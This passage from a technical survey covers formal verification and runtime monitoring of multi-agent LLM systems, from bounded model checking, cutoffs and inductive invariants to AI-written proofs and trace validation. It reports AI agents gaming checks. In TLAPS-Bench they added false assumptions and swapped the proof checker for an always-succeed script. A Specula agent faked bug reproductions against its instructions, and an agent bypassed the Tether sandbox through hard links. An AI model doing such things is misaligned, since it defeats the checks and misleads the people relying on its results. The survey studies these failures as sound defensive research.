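| Implementation fault | The document forbids the run, but the software permits it | The document requires consent before delegation, but the library never checks |
| Both | The document is too weak and the software is also unsafe | The document doesn't mention consent, and the library doesn't check for it |
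| Modelling error | The model contains something the document doesn't support | The model gives the worker access to an account it can't reach |
| Ambiguity | The document has more than one reasonable reading | "Sensitive actions need approval" may or may not cover delegation |

Each class calls for a different action. Software maintainers can fix a missing check, but the protocol's maintainers must decide how to resolve an ambiguity, and the researcher should correct the model if the error is there.

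The first three classes are harder to tell apart in practice because AgentRFC turns "must" clauses into invariants instead of guards. If a clause were a guard, the model would obey it, and TLC could never find a violation. As an invariant, it can fail even though the document explicitly forbids the behaviour. By the definitions in the table, software that ignores such a clause has an implementation fault. But in one clear case where the reference software ignores a "must" rule, the follow-up's grid lists a failure of both the specification and the software.

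A separate set of labels records why each property is in the list. The document may require it, recommend it or not mention it, or the whole topic may be missing from the protocol. Only breaking a "must" rule counts as violating the protocol. In AgentRFC's table of nine examples, two properties rest on "must" clauses and three on recommendations. The other four come from Zheng and Zhang, who consider them necessary.

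The models have two or three agents and two capabilities, which limits what a pass proves but doesn't invalidate a counterexample. Zheng and Zhang also withhold full traces and some results until the affected developers have had time to respond. This is a more serious limit because outsiders can't check how many of the 20 combined failures depend on the bridge or how many counterexamples fall into each class.

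AgentRFC calls ANP the Agent Negotiation Protocol and says it is the least mature of the five protocols, with the highest share of ambiguous findings. The follow-up calls it the Agent Network Protocol and says it has the strongest built-in security, including verified identities and encryption. ANP also passes the follow-up's message-format and session checks. Either ANP's documents changed greatly within three months or AgentRFC's model used the wrong ones, so AgentRFC's results for ANP deserve little weight.

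A counterexample shows that an unsafe path exists, but it doesn't show how often a language model would follow that path. *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (2026) makes the same distinction and tests live models instead.

### What it costs to check composed agents

The August 2026 survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* says that combining agents makes verification fundamentally harder. According to the survey, verification takes polynomial time for one agent but is PSPACE-complete for several, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The survey relies on *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Branching-Time Model Checking* (Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper, 1999) for this result rather than proving it.

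Kupferman and colleagues show that any computation with limited memory can be turned into a set of concurrent processes, one for each cell of the machine's memory tape. The process for the current cell also holds the machine's internal state, and passes it to a neighbour in a shared step when the machine moves. The processes can then reach a certain state exactly when the computation accepts. Plain reachability is therefore already hard, and checking an invariant is no easier.

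However, the survey draws too strong a conclusion from the theorem, because the proof needs the number of processes to grow with the problem. For a fixed number of agents, the combined state count is polynomial in the size of each agent's machine. Two agents with 1,000 states each have at most a million combinations, and three have at most a billion. That may still be too many to search, but the theorem doesn't show that a system of two or three agents is in a harder complexity class than a single agent.

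The comparison also measures size differently for one agent than for several. It counts all the states of a single agent, but for several agents it counts only the states of the separate parts, which can be far fewer than their combinations. A single agent can have a compact description too, since 40 true-or-false variables allow more than a trillion states. The memory cells in the proof could be variables of one agent, so the difficulty comes from compact descriptions as much as from having several agents.

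The theorem shows that the composed problem is PSPACE-complete. The survey also calls the problem "strictly harder" than one solvable in polynomial time, which follows only if PSPACE-complete problems need more than polynomial time. That is commonly assumed, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

Some of the survey's other results concern what a group of agents can force to happen, whatever everyone else does. This question is undecidable when agents have imperfect information and perfect memory, a case the survey considers realistic because language-model agents can't see each other's reasoning. The result doesn't apply to checking an invariant, which only requires determining whether any order of steps reaches a bad state. For the same reason, the survey's criticism that two earlier studies collapse several agents into one machine matters little for invariants, provided the machine includes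 every interleaving.

With perfect information, the survey's complexity table lists the same question as polynomial in the number of agents. Its text gives a weaker bound, polynomial in the size of the combined structure, which can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* recommends assume-guarantee contracts between agents to avoid searching their combined states, but calls adapting these contracts to unpredictable model outputs an open challenge. The challenge is manageable for a rule such as "every payment has consent", because code can block any payment without consent, whatever the model outputs. A promise that a summary contains no instructions copied from a web page is much harder to use, because no simple guard can enforce it.

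## What a bounded result leaves out, and proofs without bounds

Code can block a payment whatever a language model outputs, but someone still has to show that the guards are sufficient, and a model checker shows this only within its bounds. Suppose the two purchasing agents have a budget of 16 instead of 10, and each item still costs 6. They can spend at most 12, so all six orders of their steps are safe and TLC reports a pass, even though the agents still check the budget and pay in separate steps. With a third agent, this fault can lead to overspending, because all three can check while *spent* is 0 and then pay, which takes *spent* to 18.

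### What each bound can hide

The other bounds can also hide faults. Each search in the table finds no violation in a version of this system with a budget of 16, but a slightly larger search would find one. The price is 6 unless the table gives a different one.

| Bound | A search that passes | The failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Two agents | Three agents check before anyone pays, and spend 18 |
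| Number of steps | Three agents, up to five steps | The third payment comes at step six |
| Queue length | Three agents that check and queue a payment request in one step, with room for one request | With room for two, B and C can both queue requests after A has paid, and *spent* rises from 6 to 18 |
| Data values | Two agents, prices from 1 to 8 | At a price of 9, both checks pass and the agents spend 18 |
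| Forced switches | Four agents, an overdraft that lets *spent* reach 20, and at most one forced switch | With two forced switches, the agents can spend 24 |

Loosening one bound can make up for keeping another tight. For example, an engineer who lets the price vary from 1 to 16 will find the fault with two agents instead of three.

The limit on queues is especially hard to remove. *On Parameterized Verification Over Tree Topologies* (2026) notes that checking safety is undecidable when processes communicate asynchronously, even if their number is fixed. The limit's effect also depends on how the checker applies it, as TraceFix's test of queue limits showed.

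*TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a fault that model checking missed because of a bound. MongoDB's TLA+ specification of distributed transactions wrongly allowed one transaction to go through two routers with different read timestamps, so the transaction could see the database as it stood at two different moments. The model-checking configuration had only one router, so it could never produce this run. An AI agent found the fault while the researchers were preparing the specification for proof.

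### The small-scope hypothesis

Engineers accept such gaps because they expect most faults to show up in some small instance. This is the small-scope hypothesis, usually associated with Alloy, a specification language whose analyser tries every instance up to a chosen size. Several earlier results fit the hypothesis. Khan's four anomalies all appeared with at most two agents, and every bug in Musuvathi and Qadeer's experiments needed three forced switches or fewer.

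This kind of evidence includes only the faults a search found, so a search with three agents would miss a fault that needs nine.

*The Output-Space Hypothesis* (2026) tests a related idea on tensor programs, the numerical code used in machine learning. Its tool checks whether two programs agree, one output position at a time. Of 226 bugs found this way, 213 appeared at every position sampled. The rarest appeared at 0.1% of positions, and the tool checked 1,289 of them before finding it. These results support the view that faults are rarely confined to one small part of a system, but they concern output positions rather than the number of components, and they have the same selection problem.

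The hypothesis can't be a theorem, because for any number of agents $k$, the flawed purchasing system with a budget of $6k$ is safe for $k$ agents and fails for $k+1$. At a budget of 600, a search with 100 agents would miss the flaw. An engineer can avoid this by shrinking the budget along with the number of agents, since two agents are enough to reveal the flaw when the budget is 10. The hypothesis is only that some small instance exposes the flaw, and choosing that instance takes judgement.

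Checking a system with fewer processes can miss a violation. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (2020) constructs a small process with a state that can be reached only when at least 16 processes take part. If that state were the violation, every search with 15 or fewer processes would miss it.

### Checking every number of agents

It would be better to check the property for every number of agents at once, but Apt and Kozen proved in 1986 that no method can do this for all systems. *Safety Verification of Wait-Only Non-Blocking Broadcast Protocols* (2024) notes that their result holds even when every process is a finite-state machine.

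The construction from the previous section, in which each process acts as one cell of a computer's memory, shows why the problem is undecidable. With $n$ processes, the system can carry out any computation that fits in $n$ cells, and it gets stuck if the computation needs more. Let the invariant be "the computation never halts". The invariant fails for some $n$ exactly when the computation halts, because a halting computation uses only finitely many cells. A method that could determine whether the invariant holds for every $n$ could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

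Some restricted kinds of system have a cutoff, which means that if a property holds for every size up to a certain number of processes, it holds for all larger sizes too. The classic case is a ring of identical processes that pass a token in one direction. *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* (2013) gives a cutoff of $2k$ for such rings, where $k$ is the number of processes the property refers to at once. "No two processes use the printer at the same time" refers to two, so checking rings of up to four processes is enough. The result requires that the token carry no data and that the property not count individual steps.

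The flawed purchasing system with a budget of 16 has a cutoff of three, but we learn this only by finding the fault. More generally, if extra agents can stay idle, the smallest system size that violates an invariant is a cutoff for that invariant. If no size violates it, any number is a cutoff. It is hard to find a cutoff without already knowing whether the invariant holds for every size. Cutoffs can also be too large to use in practice. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* explains that they can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials in systems where one process can broadcast to all the others.

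*Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) gives a procedure that finds cutoffs for some multi-agent systems, though a cutoff isn't guaranteed to exist. When the procedure finds one, the MCMAS checker can examine the small instances. The procedure covers properties about what agents know as well as what they do. Justifying Parakhin's belief that three agents stand for ten in Token Coherence would require a cutoff theorem. These theorems usually require interchangeable agents, so they fit shared coordination code better than teams in which a planner, a reviewer and an executor follow different rules.

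### Removing the limit on steps

For a fixed number of agents, the depth-bounded formula gives a full proof if the depth is large enough to cover every reachable state. The smallest such depth is hard to compute, but a solver can test a cruder condition by searching for a run of $k+1$ steps that never repeats a state. If no such run exists, every reachable state can be reached within $k$ steps, because the shortest route to a state never repeats one.

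In the purchasing example, each agent takes two steps, so a depth of $2n$ is enough for $n$ agents. If an agent can retry up to 1,000 times and the specification counts the retries, each retry leads to a new state, so the depth must grow with the retry limit.

Another method, $k$-induction, avoids searching that deep. It has two parts. The first is an ordinary bounded search, which shows that the invariant $P$ holds in the first $k$ states of every run. The second shows that $k$ good states in a row always lead to another good one:

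$$\bigwedge_{i=0}^{k-1} \bigl(P(s_i) \land R(s_i, s_{i+1})\bigr) \;\Rightarrow\; P(s_k).$$

If both parts hold, no run can reach a bad state, because the first one would have to come right after $k$ good states in a row. With $k = 1$, this is ordinary mathematical induction.

The second part doesn't require $s_0$ to be reachable, which makes it easy to state but often causes it to fail. In the flawed system with two agents and a budget of 16, the invariant is true, but for $k = 1$ the solver can return a state in which *spent* is 12 and A has passed its check and is about to pay. For $k = 4$, it can start with *spent* at 10 before either agent has moved. Both agents check, then both pay, and *spent* reaches 22.

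Neither starting state can occur in a real run. The proof succeeds at $k = 5$, but only because two agents with two steps each can't take five steps. Even then, the engineer has to exclude steps that change nothing, or the solver can pad the run with them. In this case $k$-induction achieves no more than a complete search would. Encoding for the solver why those starting states are impossible would help more.

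### Inductive invariants

An inductive invariant is a condition that is true initially and that every transition preserves. If it also implies the desired property, that property holds in runs of any length. The simplest example is the repaired purchasing system, in which an agent checks and pays in one step:

1. At the start, *spent* is 0, which is within the budget.
2. If *spent* is within the budget before a step, an agent buys only if *spent* plus 6 is also within the budget, and otherwise *spent* doesn't change.

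These two lines don't refer to the number of agents, so they prove the invariant for any number. Apt and Kozen showed that no method works for every system, but their result doesn't rule out a proof for a particular one.

The flawed version with two agents and a budget of 16 needs more. "*Spent* is at most 16" is true in every reachable state but isn't inductive, as the solver's impossible starting states showed. The missing fact is

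$$spent = 6 \times paid,$$

where *paid* is the number of agents that have paid. Both sides are 0 at the start. A check changes neither, and so does the second step of an agent whose check failed. A payment adds 6 to *spent* and 1 to *paid*. The equation is therefore inductive, and since at most two agents can pay, *spent* never exceeds 12.

With three agents the equation still holds, but it allows *spent* to reach 18. The proof therefore shows, as TLC's pass does not, that the result depends on having only two agents.

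To test a candidate invariant with Apalache, an engineer can use the candidate as the initial condition and search one step ahead. If Apalache finds a violation, either the system has a real fault or the candidate needs another condition to exclude a state the system can't reach.

Proofs about larger systems need less obvious facts. Cheng and colleagues show this for the data store etcd's implementation of Raft, a protocol by which servers elect a leader. The property to prove is that no two servers lead in the same term, but this alone doesn't exclude a state in which one server leads and another is about to win the same term. The invariant adds that every leader has votes from a majority and that nobody votes for two candidates in one term. Any two majorities share a voter, so no term can have two leaders.

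Finding such facts is usually the hardest part of a proof. *DissProve* (2026) identifies a class of protocols for which software can prove safety automatically, but describes full automation as still elusive for distributed protocols in general.

### Proofs written by language models

Language models can now write many of these proofs, and a proof checker can verify them without relying on the model. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to the security of agents that run shell commands. Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and infers from the system calls what the command read, wrote or sent. It keeps the changes only if a policy allows those actions. Labels follow the data, so if an agent copies a sensitive file over a public report, Tether stops it from uploading the report to an outside site.

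Sistla and colleagues used a language model to help prove seven invariants about a 24-rule policy in Lean. Two of these invariants are that data labelled "secret" never leaves the local machine or network, and that an agent can't gain administrator rights after seeing sensitive data. The proofs use induction over the sequence of actions, so they cover runs of any length.

A third invariant is that an agent starting without secret data never obtains any. Tether keeps a label for the most confidential data the agent has seen. Only reading a file or receiving network data can raise this label, and the policy forbids both when the source is labelled secret, so a label below "secret" stays below it after any action. The proof must also show that copies of secret data keep their label.

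A policy that denied every action would satisfy all seven invariants, so Tether's results on harmless tasks matter as well. On two benchmarks of recorded agent runs, Tether blocked all 344 attacks whose actions it could model and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs. Sistla and colleagues don't report what resources the proofs required.

TLAPS-Bench measures how well AI agents write proofs for TLAPS, the proof system for TLA+. It has 265 properties from 95 specifications of real systems and protocols. Cheng and colleagues tested four models on 70 of them. The agents received the specification and the property and had to find every other fact the proof needed. They could use TLC and Apalache to test their guesses.

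The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31 of the 70 properties in at least one of three attempts. Cheng and colleagues deliberately keep the set hard by retiring properties that have become too easy, so the success rate on typical specifications is probably higher. But 15 of the 31 come from one cache protocol, for which Sol proved every property. On the other 11 specifications, it proved 16 of 55.

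Most failed attempts, 1,455 of 2,068, ended with an incomplete proof. Often the agent hadn't found a strong enough inductive invariant, or had proved useful lemmas without connecting them to the goal. The choice of invariant mattered greatly for ZooKeeper, a coordination service. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote about 13,000 lines of intermediate proofs about leadership and failed. GPT-6 Astra treated recorded votes and in-transit acknowledgements alike as claims of support for a leader, and proved both leadership properties.

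The agents also tried to cheat. One added a false assumption, from which any conclusion follows, and another replaced the proof checker with a script that always reported success. Cheng and colleagues therefore make the specification read-only and check each finished proof in a fresh environment.

Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) worked on a much larger scale in *TLA-Verus*. They collected 16,459 pairs, each a TLA+ specification and a property, from public code repositories. They translated the pairs for Verus, the Rust proof tool that Khan used, trying both a conventional translation program and a language model.

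| Project | Properties attempted | Proved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 7 invariants of one policy | 7 | Not reported |
| TLAPS-Bench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 70 | 31 | $329 for all three attempts, or about $10.60 per property proved |
| TLA-Verus, translated by a program | 5,160 | 3,094 | About $1.67 per proof |
| TLA-Verus, translated by a language model | 500 | 492 | About $2.07 per proof |

Strelbytska and colleagues drew the 500 properties in the last row from those they had already proved in the other translation, so the result doesn't mean that 98% of all properties can be proved. The two costs per proof also come from these easier cases. For the 2,066 unproved properties in the row above, the system can't reliably distinguish false properties from ones that are just hard to prove. Translation and proof search for the whole project cost about $29,500.

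The success rates of TLAPS-Bench and TLA-Verus aren't comparable, since one keeps the hard problems and the other includes many easy ones. But at a few dollars per proof, cost is no longer a good reason to stop at a bounded check for a small coordination protocol. The translations are a weakness, because nothing guarantees that the Verus version means the same as the original TLA+.

### Why liveness is often left out

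All seven of Tether's invariants are safety properties, the only kind a monitor can enforce from the run so far. Engineers also state liveness properties less often than safety properties. In TLA-Verus's larger set of translations, 1,443 of the 12,352 usable properties (12%) are liveness properties.

Invariants can't require progress, so the usual liveness proof adds a quantity that falls as the system advances and can't fall forever. In the purchasing example, each agent has 2 points before its check, 1 before its payment step and 0 afterwards. Every step lowers the total by 1. Under the fairness assumption that some possible step eventually happens, the total must reach 0, so all the agents finish.

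This argument fails if a lost reply can send an agent back to its check, because the total rises again. The engineer then has to limit the number of retries or assume that calls eventually succeed.

Liveness is harder for AI provers too. Strelbytska and colleagues tested 11 models on ten liveness tasks and ten tasks for each of three kinds of safety property. Summed over the models, they solved 58 of 110 liveness tasks, compared with 73 to 76 of 110 for each kind of safety property. Length doesn't explain the gap, because the liveness tasks were about as long as two of the three kinds of safety task. The strongest models still solved all ten liveness tasks, and in TLAPS-Bench Sol and Astra both proved the cache protocol's liveness and safety properties.

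Leaving liveness out can make a safety proof worthless. Strelbytska and colleagues describe a public specification of a Raft-style protocol in which no two nodes should lead in the same term. The AI prover first declared this property false and gave a ten-step run ending with two leaders. A second language model, acting as reviewer, found that the first step was impossible because a node had to send messages to two others at once, which the specification described as giving the message pool two different values in the same step. With three or more nodes, the system could never leave its initial state.

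The prover then proved the safety property, which was true because no node in a cluster of two or more could even become a candidate. The specification also has a liveness property, which requires that some node eventually become leader. This property fails in every run with three or more nodes, so checking it would have exposed the error.

### What an unbounded proof still can't cover

A proof for any number of agents and steps still covers only the behaviour in the specification. Tether's proofs cover 11 abstract actions, such as reading, copying and uploading. A separate program has to translate each command's effects into those actions. Sistla and colleagues had a language-model agent try to get around Tether, and 40% of its attacks on an early version succeeded. One cause was that the translation missed hard links, which give a file a second name. Proofs about the abstract actions can't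 reveal such a gap. After two rounds of fixes, no attack in the test succeeded, but this is a test result and not part of the proof.

The printed policy suggests another gap. It lets an agent upload a secret file to a server on the same machine, and an upload changes no labels. If the server later sent the contents back, Tether would check the reply against the server's label, which may be public. The secret could then reach the agent despite the proved invariant. The proof presumably doesn't cover this route, because it doesn't model what a server does with the data it receives.

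The property may also be the wrong one. Tether can't stop an agent from writing malicious code into a file it is allowed to edit, because no forbidden flow of data occurs. Similarly, the two-line budget proof guarantees that *spent* stays within the budget, but *spent* may leave out delivery charges or payments from a second account, and the agents could use the whole budget on goods nobody wanted. The proof also stops applying to the real system if a developer later splits the check from the payment in the code without updating the specification.

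## Keeping the specification true to the running system

Drift of this kind led to an outage of Amazon's DynamoDB in October 2025. Moreira and Pintor, in *A new LLM-friendly library for Model-Based Testing*, describe a talk about it by Craig Howard of AWS. After the outage, his team used an AI assistant to build a TLA+ model from old design documents and code comments. The model showed that the original design was correct, but later changes to the code had departed from it in small details and introduced a race condition. Proving the original design correct would therefore not have prevented the outage.

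A safety proof about the specification applies to the running system only if the specification allows everything the system does. Engineers can test this by checking recorded runs of the code against the specification. They can also test the reverse, whether the code can do everything the specification allows. MongoDB (2025) explains both tests in an account of its own attempts.

The table shows how four methods apply to the purchasing agents. The specification describes the repaired version, in which an agent checks and pays in one step, but a developer has since split that step in the code.

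| Method | What happens with the drifted code | What the method can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Check recorded runs against the specification | It rejects a run that spends 12, but accepts one in which the agents buy in turn | Behaviour that no recorded run shows, or a specification that allows too much |
| Generate tests from the specification | The tests pass, because each makes one purchase at a time | Behaviour of the code that the specification lacks |
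| Replay counterexamples on the real system | There is nothing to replay, because the specification is safe | Faults that the specification leaves out |
| Monitor live runs | It can block the second payment if it sees both agents' calls | Orders that haven't happened yet, and effects it can't observe |

### Checking recorded runs

In trace validation, an engineer adds logging statements that record each relevant action and the values of the variables after it. A script translates the log into the specification's terms, and TLC checks whether the specification has a matching run. If TLC can't match the log past some event, the code and the specification diverged at or before that event.

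In 2020, MongoDB's engineers tried to check recorded runs of a group of three database servers against a specification, using about 300 existing tests and a randomised one. No recorded run matched. The engineers needed a month to log a consistent snapshot of the variables, because many threads were changing them at once. The specification also had the old leader step down and the new one take over in a single step, whereas in the code the old leader steps down first. The engineers had chosen this simplification because the specification was about something else. They gave up after ten weeks.

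Newer versions of TLC can infer values missing from a log. This saves effort, but each missing value gives TLC another way to match a faulty run to the specification, so it may miss the fault. The risk is greater when the engineer checks recorded steps one at a time. *Yet more code conformance checking* does this with Apalache to avoid reconstructing what the system's environment did.

Suppose the log records *spent* but not the agents' remembered answers, and a bug lets B pay after a failed check. In the log, A checks and pays, then B checks and pays, and *spent* reaches 12. Each step is legal by itself under the original budget module, because B may pay if its check passed. The bug is visible only in the whole run, because B's check can't have passed when *spent* was already 6.

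A mismatch can come from an error in the system, its logging statements or the specification. *OmniLink* (2026), which presents a trace validator for concurrent programs, treats all three as equally suspect. Khan's refinement proofs avoid sampling, but they work only on code that a proof tool can analyse.

### Models that wrote the textbook protocol

Trace validation can also measure how well language models specify existing code. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, built a benchmark from eleven real systems, ranging from small locks to ZooKeeper's leader election, which has 5,360 lines of Java. Each task lists the actions to include and the details to leave out. The benchmark has four measures:

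- *Syntax*: whether the specification is valid TLA+, with partial credit for valid actions.
- *Runtime*: the share of its actions that TLC can execute without an error.
- *Conformance*: the share of the code's logged actions that the specification reproduces.
- *Invariants*: the share of the properties supplied with the task that hold when TLC checks them.

On a spinlock, a simple lock that waiting threads keep trying to take, all four language models scored at least 80% for conformance. Given the task description and the source code of etcd's Raft implementation, only Claude Sonnet 4 produced valid TLA+. Its specification hardly described etcd, scoring 7.69% for conformance, or one action in 13, yet TLC confirmed that 69.23% of the required invariants held.

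The team gave an explanation in May 2026 through SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems research. They had asked Claude for a specification of etcd's Raft and received one that looked polished and ran in TLC. But it was the specification from the appendix of the original Raft paper, with very little about how etcd divides up its steps.

Claude Sonnet's specification of ZooKeeper's elections contains two such mistakes. When a server changes its vote, ZooKeeper replaces the old vote with the new one, but the specification keeps both. A later count can therefore include the same server twice and lead to a state that ZooKeeper never enters. The other mistake omits real behaviour. When a server in election round 1 receives a message from round 2, ZooKeeper moves the server to round 2 and then processes the message. The specification ignores the message, so TLC never explores what follows,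 although this happens in every election.

The team found these mistakes by cutting recorded runs into windows, each with a state, an action and the next state. TLC starts the specification in the window's first state and tests whether the action can produce the next state. This scores each action separately, but only if it appears in the recorded runs. One locking operation had no windows because the test runs never used it.

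The newest scores come from Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Specula*, which presents a system that writes TLA+ models of existing code and uses them to find bugs:

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4 on etcd's Raft, 2025 | Leading models on all eleven systems, May 2026 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8, July 2026 | Specula with Opus 4.8, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 100% | most near 100% | 100% | 100% |
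| Runtime | 25% | 30% to 92% | 79% | 100% |
| Conformance | 7.7% | average about 46% | 70% | 100% |
| Invariants | 69.2% | average about 41% | 84% | 100% |

The July scores are for five other systems, with invariants that the Specula team wrote, so the rise from 46% to 70% doesn't measure progress on the same tasks. According to SIGOPS, Specula also gets full marks for conformance and invariants on the original eleven systems. The bugs it finds are better evidence of its usefulness than these marks, because Specula keeps repairing its model until it passes much the same tests that the benchmark applies.

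### Generating tests from the specification

Test generation starts with a run of the specification and forces the code to follow it. MongoDB had more success with this method, on a product that merged conflicting edits from several mobile devices. Max Hirschhorn, an engineer, spent two weeks translating 21 rules for merging array changes from C++ into TLA+. He limited the model to three participants, each making one edit to a three-element array. TLC listed 30,184 states and 4,913 complete runs, as would be expected if each participant has 17 possible edits ($17^3 = 4913$).

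He turned every run into a test. Together, these tests covered every branch of the merging code, while the handwritten tests covered 21% and millions of runs with random inputs covered 92%. The one bug he reports came to light before the tests existed. TLC crashed from endless recursion when one participant swapped two elements while another moved one, and the C++ code turned out to have the same flaw.

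Testing every run is feasible only for very small models, and even the simple purchasing example has about 2.4 quadrillion interleavings with ten agents. Quint Connect, a library that Moreira and Pintor describe, therefore lets developers replay a selection of runs. Quint is a specification language based on the same logic as TLA+, with a syntax closer to that of ordinary programming languages. For each action in the specification, the developer names the matching call in the Rust code. The developer also writes a function that translates the program's state into the specification's. The library then replays chosen or random runs, a thousand in one example, and compares the two states after every step.

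Language models can write most of this connecting code. Moreira and Pintor prefer this to asking a model whether the system's code matches the specification, because the finished tests don't depend on a model's judgement each time they run. On the Emerald project, they took less than one person-week to find a bug, which the team already knew about.

Moreira's *Reliable Software in the LLM Era* describes a larger trial on Malachite, software that lets a group of computers agree on a result even if some are malicious. The team switched Malachite to a faster protocol. Changing and checking the specification took about two days and exposed two small errors in the English description. Writing and testing the code took about another week. Such a change was usually estimated to take a couple of months, but the team already had a specification of the old protocol.

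Moreira and Pintor use the DynamoDB outage to argue for their library, but replay might not have prevented it. The code allowed a race that the design did not, so no run of the design contained the race, and replaying one could expose it only by accident. Checking recorded runs is a more direct way to look for such behaviour, and Moreira and Pintor list it as future work for Quint.

### Konnov's test loop

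Konnov's method tests in both directions during a single run. A program called a test harness connects Apalache to the real software and repeats four steps:

1. It asks Apalache for an input that the specification allows next.
2. It sends that input to the software and waits for the reply.
3. It adds the reply to Apalache's constraints.
4. It asks whether any run of the specification fits everything seen so far, and reports an error if none does.

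The software needs no logging statements, because the harness observes only network messages. An internal error therefore stays hidden until it changes a reply.

Konnov first tested several programs that implement TFTP, a simple protocol for transferring files. He wrote the specification himself in 13 hours, and a coding agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the harness from a prompt that took him five hours. Debugging the harness took another week. Many of the early mismatches came from his own mistakes, such as a wrong assumption about timeouts or about which port sends an error message. *Code conformance yet again, this time with SMT* (Konnov, 2025) summarizes the result as plenty of bugs in the specification and a few surprises in the implementations. His slides from April 2026 report two implementation bugs from two weeks of work.

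In March 2026, coding agents using newer Claude and GPT models wrote the specification for ZooKeeper as well as the harness. Within a week, they produced models of five protocols and a working harness, sometimes running unattended for an hour or two at a time. After about a month, the tests had found no bugs in ZooKeeper. Konnov warns that the agents sometimes cut corners badly and still need human review.

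The failure to find bugs in ZooKeeper may mean that the tested behaviour is correct, or that the specification accepts almost any reply. Planting a known bug in ZooKeeper and running the harness again would help distinguish these cases.

### How Specula ties a model to code

Specula combines recorded runs with replayed counterexamples and leaves all the work to coding agents:

1. The agents read the code, tests and bug reports, and write invariants with evidence for each.
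2. They write a TLA+ model, noting which part of the code each action and variable comes from, and derive smaller models for scenarios that look risky.
3. They add logging to the code, run it, and use TLC to check that the model allows the recorded runs.
4. If it doesn't, they repair the model or the logging, and check the repaired model against the invariants.
5. They search the models for violations and try to reproduce each one in the real code, for example by adding pauses that force a particular order of events.

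The fourth step checks invariants because agents tend to make a model fit the recordings by allowing too much. In a model of the database Kudu, a server should delete the end of its log only if that part conflicts with a new message. An agent's repair made the server delete it every time, which matched the recorded runs. TLC then found that a delayed message could erase an entry the servers had already committed.

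The opposite mistake is harder to catch. Suppose the model correctly includes a rare race, but the agent mistakes the resulting violation for a modelling error and removes the race from the model. Cheng and colleagues expect trace validation to reject the change, but it can do so only if a recorded run contains the race, and rare races are the least likely to be recorded. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a gap between model and code can leave a bug undetected.

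Specula found 249 bugs, 207 of them new, in 48 systems. Developers have confirmed 68 of the 89 bugs the team reported, and fixed 24. Model checking exposed 200, and the agents noticed the other 49 while reading and modelling the code. Half of the counterexamples had nine steps or fewer. One bug, in a library that comes with the GCC compiler, had been there since 2021. If a task finished just after all the other threads had gone to sleep, a woken thread could go back to sleep with work still waiting, and the program would hang.

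Cheng and colleagues report no false positives in the final list, after replay has removed the mistakes. Of the violations that Specula tried to reproduce, 47.5% were real bugs and 48.8% came from errors in the model or the invariants, so without replay developers would have received about as many false reports as true ones. A reproduced violation can still be harmless if the agents inferred the wrong invariant.

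The reliability of replay also depends on the agent that performs it. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, Specula found 10 of the 62 bugs it had found in five systems with Opus 4.8. It also "reproduced" six false bugs by putting the running system into an illegal state, which its instructions forbid.

On the same five systems, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 but without Specula found two bugs and reported five false ones. With standard TLA+ tools added, it found three and reported two false ones. The difference from Specula's results is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of conformance checks, because Specula also checked more invariants, built separate models for risky scenarios, and cost about 5 to 37 times as much per system as the plain agent. Giving the plain agent the same budget would have been a fairer test. Specula's median cost of $57 per system is low compared with the cost of the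 months that experts used to spend.

### What carries over to agent systems

The 48 systems Specula checks are systems software, such as databases, network software and shared data structures, and none is an agent system. Much of the method should still work for orchestration code, which has the same queues, locks and retries, and already passes each tool call through a point where a program can log it. Zheng and Zhang have replayed counterexamples as real calls to agent-protocol software.

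An engineer can replay a counterexample in which both purchasing agents decide to buy by replacing each language model call with a stored answer. If the overspend then occurs, the orchestration code has a real fault, even if the models would rarely give those answers. Stored answers can also be used to record runs of rare cases, such as a model returning unreadable text, which may not appear in a thousand ordinary logs.

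### Monitoring an agent's run

A monitor checks the calls that the agent proposes, so it doesn't have to predict the language model's choices. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for agents that use skills, the instruction documents that HEXIS also starts from. VIGIL turns each tool call into an event with an action, named arguments, an output and a success or failure status. Claude Opus 4.6 then translates the skill's written rules into a small policy language, and the solver Z3 checks each rule against the events.

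A rule that every payment needs an earlier approval for the same order looks like this:

$$\text{prec}(pay \land order = x,\; approve \land order = x).$$

If the run contains an approval for order 7 and then a payment for order 8, no earlier approval matches the payment, so Z3 reports a contradiction and identifies the payment as the cause. Every value in a recorded run is already known, so Z3 only needs to evaluate the rule, not search for possible runs.

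Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs that they had labelled by hand:

| Method | Violations caught, out of 72 | False alarms, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 judging the whole run | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

Progent and AgentSpec check each call when the agent proposes it, so they have trouble enforcing rules that depend on earlier events. On AgentDojo, where a single call is usually enough to reveal the violation, VIGIL and the judging model performed almost the same.

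VIGIL's 10% false-alarm rate matters more when violations are rare. If only one run in 100 broke a rule, VIGIL would raise about ten false alarms for every violation it caught. A second study covered 216 runs with published skills, and 34 of VIGIL's 44 alerts were correct. At least 16% of those runs contained a violation, so the share of correct alerts could be much lower in a system that breaks rules less often.

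VIGIL can't detect what happens inside scripts. In one case it missed, a script was supposed to create an archive and check it before deleting the original file. The script deleted the file without checking the archive, but VIGIL detected only a single call to the script. Some false alarms came from translating the rules. In a rule about bulk changes to a calendar, the translation dropped the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged the agent for moving a single appointment.

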